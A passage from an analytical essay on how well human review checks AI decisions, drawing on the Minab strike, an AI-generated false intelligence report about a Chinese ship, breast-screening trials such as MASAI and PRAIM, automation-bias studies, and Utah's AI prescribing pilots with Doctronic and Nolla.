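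So there was time to check the fixed targets, and haste is a poor excuse for missing this one. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could have sent any anomaly for computer comparison with older images. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is also unclear whether Central Command skipped it.

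### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was getting ready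 when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the intercept. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An officer might have asked where a chatbot's answer came from, but the same claim in the usual report format looked as though an analyst had weighed the evidence and stood behind it. The report did not show that the claim came from a chatbot, the one fact that would have prompted readers to check it. According to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

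Human review worked in this case, if CNN's sources are right, but it came very late and depended on somebody choosing to do it. The officials who stopped the boarding checked the evidence behind the report, which nobody seems to have done for the Minab entry. They also had a reason to be careful, since boarding a Chinese ship could start a war with China. One building among a thousand in Iran is unlikely to have received the same attention.

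### The case for speed and for more machine checks

A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and its missiles may kill people if staff spend an hour vetting it. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped American leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react", O'Connor reports. There is also a military reason to strike a thousand fixed sites on the same day, before the enemy can move people and equipment out of them. Staff can still check those sites over the preceding weeks.

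Drawing up targets quickly does not always bring victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. He also warned that relying so heavily on one system to combine intelligence means a single design flaw can have very large effects.

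More automation could nevertheless have saved the school. Some targeting specialists told the Los Angeles Times that software should compare each target with services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. This seems right for fixed sites, because software can check every entry every week, which is too tedious for people to do reliably. The New Arab reports that a separate surveillance tool had already detected the changes at Minab, but the finding never reached the database. A flag should prompt a closer look, not automatic removal from the list, because an enemy could otherwise protect a barracks by registering it as a school.

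A flag is also useless if officials can click past it, as CNN's sources say they did. If much of the database is old, many entries will carry a warning about age, and people will learn to ignore it. Participants in the experiment by Jackson and colleagues did the same with an aid that gave false alarms. A better rule would keep an old entry off the strike list until somebody attached a recent image and signed for it, so that the building would not be bombed if nobody did.

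Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one will check the answer afterwards. Without this check, commanders cannot tell whether their tools are making things better. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Congress had set up a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut it before the war, according to Michigan Public.

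### Changes since Minab, and Britain's plan

After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced a programme of AI agents, which The Decoder regards as a step towards automated cross-checks. While the inquiry remains unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether any changes at Central Command fix the faults it found. The military could easily say, without revealing secrets, whether vetting is now compulsory for fixed targets and whether a target entry over a certain age now blocks a strike.

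Britain is building a similar system. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. For instance, a satellite might spot a target and a drone or fighter jet might attack it soon afterwards. Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify and attack targets. The phrase is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

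One description of the British plan is "autonomous by default, human by exception". That would be unremarkable for moving data between sensors and headquarters, but for strikes it would replace human approval with something weaker than a veto, because a person would not see most cases. Human control would then depend on what counts as an exception, as it does with Waymo's requests for remote assistance. Under such a rule, a person would have reviewed the Minab school as a target only if the system had treated an old database entry as an exception. According to CNN, the American platform did warn about old entries, but the officials who saw the warnings went ahead.

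## AI in breast cancer screening

Screening programmes offer women without symptoms a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every year or two to find cancers early. A radiologist who reviews an AI's opinion of a mammogram is better placed than the staff who reviewed the Minab target, because the radiologist sees the original image and not just a label from an old database. Radiologists also train for years to read such images unaided. If human review works anywhere, it should work here. However, screening finds only about six cancers per 1,000 women, and people often miss rare targets.

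### Double reading and where AI enters

Most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German procedure. The two radiologists read independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and if the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. Of every 1,000 women screened, about 42 come back for tests, ten have a biopsy and six turn out to have cancer.

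Double reading takes up a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of radiologists. AI can enter in several ways:

| Use of AI | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by risk | Scores each scan, which settles whether one or two radiologists read it | Radiologists, for every woman, but usually only one of them |
| Marking | Highlights suspicious areas | Radiologists, for every woman |
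| Alert after the decision | Warns a radiologist who has just called a suspicious scan normal | Radiologists, for every woman |
| Replacing one reader | Gives the second opinion | One radiologist if the software agrees, and a consensus conference if not |
| Clearing scans | Declares some scans normal, and nobody reads them | Nobody, for the women it clears |

A radiologist's judgement is binding if the clinic has to follow it and the radiologist can decide against the software. Software removes that judgement entirely only when it clears scans without a radiologist reading them. But when software sorts scans by risk, it also decides whether a second person will read them, and no radiologist reviews that decision.

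Eisemann and colleagues report that in ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing one of the two radiologists with Google's software on British scans. Detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. But when the researchers ran the software at 12 working sites, its threshold needed resetting because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

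A radiologist who sees one scan at a time is unlikely to notice a badly set threshold. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the example of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals used before independent testing showed that it missed two-thirds of cases.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, used AI both to sort scans and to mark them. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report its main screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the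 scan before turning on the software's marks.

The last two rows of the table come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
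| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings. Nearly all the reduction in readings came from about 49,000 women whose scans had one reader instead of two.

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, show whether reduced human checking missed dangerous tumours. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure. It narrowly succeeded, because the confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the limit of 1.20.

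Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Many of the other 65 were probably cancers that double reading would have found at the next screening. Some may have been harmless tumours that would never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Harmless tumours also inflate the share of cancers that screening appears to catch. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and that none were lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is somewhat reassuring. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

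The radiologists often overrode the software's warnings. The software put 655 scans in an extra-high-risk class, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 they made. Judging whether the radiologists were right not to recall those 400 would require knowing how many of the women later developed cancer.

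MASAI compares two complete screening procedures, so it can't show whether the AI's scores or its marks helped more. It also can't show how much the radiologists contributed to finding the 338 cancers, because no group had its scans read by AI alone.

Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists search harder in high-risk scans and hesitate before recalling women with low-risk ones. This influence helps only when the score is right. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. Under MASAI's rules, the rest would go to a single radiologist who had already seen a lower score. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers, giving it to fewer than half.

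### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites, has a weaker overall comparison but a better record of individual decisions. Its software, made by Vara, tagged over half the scans as normal before anyone read them. It also had an alert, called a safety net, for scans that a radiologist called normal but the software rated highly suspicious. The alert showed where to look and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

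Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with slightly fewer recalls. But radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer, sometimes after seeing the AI's tag. Some used it for scans tagged normal and switched to their usual program for the harder ones. The estimates include a statistical correction for this. Without the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The correction seems reasonable, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the AI software.

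Radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times. They changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it may take two or three years of follow-up to learn how many of those rejections were mistakes. An advantage of the alert is that radiologists commit to a first reading before seeing it, so its content cannot influence that reading. They may still read less carefully if they know that the system could alert them to a cancer they missed.

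Radiologists could also disagree with a "normal" tag. Of 154,891 such scans in the AI group, they sent 8,032 to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with seven in the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. Compared with ordinary double reading, recalls would have been 15% lower and the detection rate 16.7% higher, almost as good as the 17.6% gain when radiologists read every scan.

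These figures are serious evidence for letting software clear the least suspicious scans. But the 20 cancers include only those the radiologists noticed, and the tag may have made them notice fewer. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag. (Sixteen seconds is less than the Israeli officers reportedly spent on a name, but the radiologists were looking at the evidence itself.) They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans tagged normal. In the group read without the AI viewer, radiologists found 2.3 per 10,000 among scans that the software also rated normal. The difference is consistent with omission errors, but it may mean nothing, because there were only 20 and 25 cancers and the radiologists partly chose the groups.

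### When the AI is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to deliberately wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a scan looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

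| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results give a rough estimate of *c* and *f*, the rates at which a reviewer rejects wrong and right advice. Anyone who rejects a correct suggestion gets the rating wrong, so the inexperienced radiologists rejected right advice 20.3% of the time. They rejected wrong advice at least 19.8% of the time, and more often if they sometimes replaced one wrong category with another. Unless they did that often, a rejection from them was almost no evidence that the advice was wrong. The very experienced radiologists rejected 17.7% of right advice and at least 45.5% of wrong advice, so their rejections were still evidence that the advice was wrong.

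The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Radiologists who hold those beliefs have good reason to follow the AI.

The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow wrong advice about an image they are looking at, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic. Thirty per cent of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than with real screening software, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without advice. A wrong category is also not always a missed cancer, because BI-RADS 1 and 2 both mean that nothing looks suspicious.

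Sánchez reviews a smaller experiment on omission errors, in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had included unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

MASAI and PRAIM both protected against part of this problem by holding back the marks or the alert until the radiologist had read the scan. In both, however, the radiologist could see a risk score or a "normal" tag beforehand. Hiding those too would make the reading more independent, but would lose the time savings and any benefit of warning radiologists about high-risk scans.

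### Does a person with AI beat either alone?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that, unlike MASAI, had measured AI alone as well as people alone and the two together. Most asked people to make a decision after seeing the AI's answer. To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is essentially

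*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores.

People and AI together did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

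One group of researchers used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Bainbridge's argument that a person cannot effectively monitor a computer that makes better decisions than they do.

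Dratsch has suggested reducing automation bias by showing users the probability of each AI output and teaching them how the system produces it, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Their experiments predate July 2023 and varied greatly, and few resembled a working clinic, so a well-designed display might still help.

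*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied why experts fail to benefit from good advice. In the study, 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists also did better when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

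The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist begins with even odds that a patient has a disease, and a shadow on the image raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI alone also gives 80%. If the AI had separate evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. If it was responding to the same shadow, the right answer would still be 80%. The correct calculation is

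odds after both = odds after own reading × *P*(AI's output | disease, own reading) / *P*(AI's output | no disease, own reading).

A radiologist who treats the AI's result as independent of their own reading counts shared evidence twice, such as a shadow on the mammogram that influenced both. Agarwal and colleagues show that this double counting can make decisions worse than they would be without AI, while giving the AI too little weight cannot do so by itself. They conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice.

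This result may not carry over to mammography. The AI was an older chest X-ray model, and the correct answers came from the combined opinion of five specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. But the result helps to explain why MASAI could succeed where giving advice alone failed. MASAI's software also directed the radiologists' time, assigning a second reader to the 7% of scans most likely to show cancer. The value of the clinical history supports the lesson of Minab that reviewers add most when they have information the machine lacks. That advantage will shrink if hospitals give the AI the patient's records too.

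### Doctors misled by language models

A radiologist can check the output of mammography software by looking at the place it marks on the image. Checking a language model's diagnosis and the reasons it gives can take as much thought as working out the diagnosis from scratch.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained almost nothing from a model that was much better at the task. A later trial of GPT-4 on patient care tasks found some improvement, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

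*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how bad AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Half the doctors received the model's real recommendations. The other half received recommendations in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

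Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points in each. Twenty hours of training did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the unaltered advice was useful.

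Showing a model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response, even when they could read the model's chain of reasoning. The confidence interval for this effect was so wide that its size is very uncertain. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the usual effect of hearing a confident opinion.

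Models newer than GPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o make fewer mistakes, but doctors will not necessarily catch a larger share of those that remain, which may be harder to spot. The Lahore University of Management Sciences has registered a trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to test whether prompts about ChatGPT-5.1's accuracy make doctors more critical of it. The trial was not yet enrolling doctors.

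### Loss of skill

Doctors may also get worse at working without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

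This was not a randomised experiment, and the season, the mix of patients or the doctors' workload might have changed at the same time. After the software arrived, patients who had a colonoscopy without it may also have differed from those who had one with it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, such as age and sex, but could not rule out the rest. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. A commentary on a different study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its results "a reassuring signal".

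Even if the drop was real, it may reflect less effort rather than lost ability, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. The drop also doesn't show that patients are worse off when the software is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

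A loss of skill does more harm when the doctor's job is to catch the software's mistakes. Suppose software misses 100 of 1,000 cancers and a radiologist catches 60 of those, leaving 40 undetected. If the radiologist's skill falls by 21%, the relative drop in the Polish study, they catch 47 and miss 53, a third more than before. The clinic would hardly notice, because the total number of cancers found falls only from 960 to 947. The radiologist would also agree with the software more often, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the software had improved.

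New radiologists may never acquire the skill if they train with AI from the start. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in MASAI had more than five years' experience of reading screening scans, and so had learned to do it without the trial's software. A clinic that adopts this arrangement now cannot assume that its radiologists will be as good at overruling the software in 15 years. It could check by having them regularly read some scans with the software off and comparing their results from year to year.

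## Utah's prescribing pilots: withdrawing the doctor's approval in stages

In the MASAI and PRAIM breast screening studies, a radiologist still read every scan, including those the software rated as normal. Utah is testing whether doctors can stop approving a machine's decisions altogether. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular licensing rules for a company for a limited time, in exchange for safeguards and monthly reports. Around the start of 2026, the office let Doctronic use AI to renew common medicines for chronic conditions. In October, it let Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne.

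Both pilots begin with a doctor approving every prescription. Doctors then review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and finally look at only a sample.

### What each system may prescribe

A patient who wants a renewal from Doctronic proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If the answers support a renewal under those guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

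Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out these steps and lists about 190 permitted drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It must pass a case to a doctor if the database shows a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and query it with one of Doctronic's doctors.

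Nolla's patients give some basic health information and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI treats mild to moderate acne and can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Nolla's clinicians handle anything else, along with patients whose weekly check-ins show they are not getting the results they want.

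Doctronic's software continues a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, whereas Nolla's chooses the initial treatment. Nolla's pilot therefore departs further from normal practice, but it probably puts patients at less risk, because a wrong cream usually does less damage than a wrong blood thinner.

### Who answers for a mistake

Both agreements protect the companies from action by the state's licensing division but leave patients free to sue. Nolla's agreement, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim or limit liability for harm from the AI's output. Doctronic's earlier agreement had no such clause, but slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board list clearer liability terms among later improvements to that pilot.

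Doctronic's renewals can carry the name of a doctor who has never dealt with the patient. The licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber. This seems fair, since the doctor would otherwise take the blame for a decision they did not make, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. But the arrangement also means a doctor's name on a prescription no longer shows that a doctor considered it.

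### What the doctor can still prevent

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes Nolla's three stages of review.

| Nolla's patients | When a doctor looks | What the doctor can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the prescription goes out | The patient receiving a wrong treatment |
| Up to the 500th | After it has gone out | Further use of a wrong treatment, but perhaps not the first doses |
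| After the 500th | Each week, for a sample | The same for sampled patients. For everyone else, only a repeat of an error that the sample reveals |

(Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would end it nearer the 600th.)

Only the first stage has a human in the loop. In the second, the doctor can only try to reverse a prescription after it goes out. Taking a few days to reverse it matters little with most acne creams but could be fatal with a blood thinner. In the third stage, the decision is fully automated for any patient outside the sample, unless the patient or a pharmacist objects.

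Doctronic's agreement has longer stages. Doctors review renewals beforehand for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If they check 10% and notice half of the serious errors in the renewals they check, they find one serious error in 20, so for each one they find, an average of 19 others reach patients undetected. If they check 5% and still notice half, the average is 39.

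Press and legal accounts of these stages vary. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the second phase samples only 10% of cases. The agreement is probably the better guide, although the state can amend it in writing.

### What an error-free run can prove

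If doctors find no serious error in Nolla's first 100 patients, the system may be very safe or it may have been lucky. Let *e* be the share of prescriptions that contain a serious error. One prescription is free of serious error with probability 1 − *e*, and *n* independent prescriptions are all free of it with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5%:

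(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05.

With *n* = 100, the answer is 2.95%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 100 would happen less than one time in 20. For large *n*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Patients, none with a serious error | Highest error rate still compatible | Chance of such a run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
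|---|---|---|
| 100 (end of Nolla's first stage) | 2.95% | 90% |
| 250 (end of Doctronic's first) | 1.19% | 78% |
| 500 (end of Nolla's second) | 0.60% | 61% |
| 1,250 (end of Doctronic's second) | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

The early stages can expose a system that often makes serious errors. One that did so in 10% of cases would almost certainly fail within 100 patients. But these stages are likely to miss rare errors, which can still affect many people once a system is in wide use. If Nolla treated 100,000 patients, an error rate of 0.6% would mean 600 serious errors. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

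Utah could keep doctors reviewing for much longer, which would delay most of the savings, or it could allow only drugs for which even the worst likely error is tolerable. A possible error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable if the harm is a rash, but not if it is internal bleeding. Nolla's pilot comes close to the second option. Topical treatments can irritate the skin, doctors avoid some of them in pregnancy, and a photograph may show something other than acne, but most of these errors do limited harm if somebody notices them within weeks.

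Doctronic's early results are harder to interpret because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs is little more than one per drug. If 12 of them took a blood thinner and all 12 renewals were sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class of drug, as Dinsmore describes, would lower that limit to 1.2% for each class if all the renewals were sound.

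The calculation also assumes that later patients and software resemble those in the test. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That may well be sensible, but a clean record from the cautious version would then be weaker evidence about the tuned version, so the count should start again.

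### Errors the reviewer would miss

An error enters the record only if the reviewing doctor notices it. If *c* is again the share of errors that reviewers catch, a clean run limits *c* times *e*, so the limit on *e* rises to about 3/(*cn*). If reviewers notice half of the serious errors, 100 clean cases are compatible with a true rate of up to 5.9%, and 500 with a rate of up to 1.2%. Half is not an especially pessimistic guess, given how often doctors in the mammography experiment followed wrong AI advice.

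Doctronic's doctors judge a renewal on the information the AI has gathered, so even a very attentive doctor would miss some errors. If a patient doesn't mention a new stomach ulcer, it will be missing from the information that both the software and the doctor use. A critic quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the system can't. As with the outdated database entry at Minab, adding a second reviewer who sees only the same information would not help.

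Access to the patient's health record would help more. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered making this a condition of the pilot, and the state's slides list "improved" requirements for health records among the changes.

Harm to patients could reveal what the reviewers missed, but Doctronic may not hear about it. The company has to report any bad outcome it becomes aware of. A patient who starts bleeding will probably go to a hospital, whose staff have no particular reason to tell Doctronic.

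### The first five months of renewals

Doctronic's early results come from its own doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and asked for more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor thought the renewal was appropriate.

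The 97% agreement rate is biased in the software's favor. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had questioned the AI, so the second review could only raise the rate. Second doctors would probably also have questioned the AI in some of the other 91% of cases. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is a fairer comparison. Even so, two doctors who see the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong.

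The doctors considered 31% of the referrals, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. In a new system, too much caution is safer than too little, although it takes up doctors' time and delays some patients' medicine.

About three months after the launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

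Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase, which the agreement sets at 250 patients. Even with no errors by that point, the true rate of serious errors could still have been about 1%. The state had already begun an independent evaluation.

Nolla had been operating for two months by early December 2026 and does not appear to have published results. Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none had a serious error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the serious error rate at 0.03%. That estimate would hold only if the cases resembled real patients and somebody competent checked each one.

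### Access and cost against medical caution

Doctronic told the state in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties are at least partly short of primary care doctors. The company charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors. Nolla charges $4.99 a month. Fadul argues that dermatologists would do more good treating melanoma than basic acne.

The supporters' best argument is that the AI should be compared with how doctors actually renew prescriptions. Doctronic says doctors often do this without any contact with the patient. If so, a doctor who carefully reassesses everyone is too high a standard. Some patients also run out of medicine while waiting for a reply, and counting only wrong prescriptions misses that harm.

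In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch. The board argued that renewals are not routine, because each refill requires a doctor to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Its chairman, Alan Smith, speaking for himself in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), said that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. He singled out blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. The American Medical Association has raised similar concerns, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

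The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that practising doctors had vetted the plan, that the AI asks about the same matters a doctor would, and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. But doctors review every renewal only in the first phase, and the board was objecting to a system designed to move beyond it. The state does require the system to be consistently safe in each phase before the next begins, and it can cancel the pilot at any time.

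Officials have since made concessions. They removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list and set up a joint working group with the board. The office's director, Zach Boyd, says they also included board members in developing the Nolla pilot.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, told the Inquirer that the resistance comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors have an interest in keeping this work and Doctronic has an interest in taking it over, but we can't tell from those interests whether a blood thinner is safe to renew by questionnaire. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, is open to AI prescribing but thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's main earlier study, by its own scientists, tested diagnosis rather than renewals, comparing its diagnoses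 with doctors' in 500 telehealth consultations.

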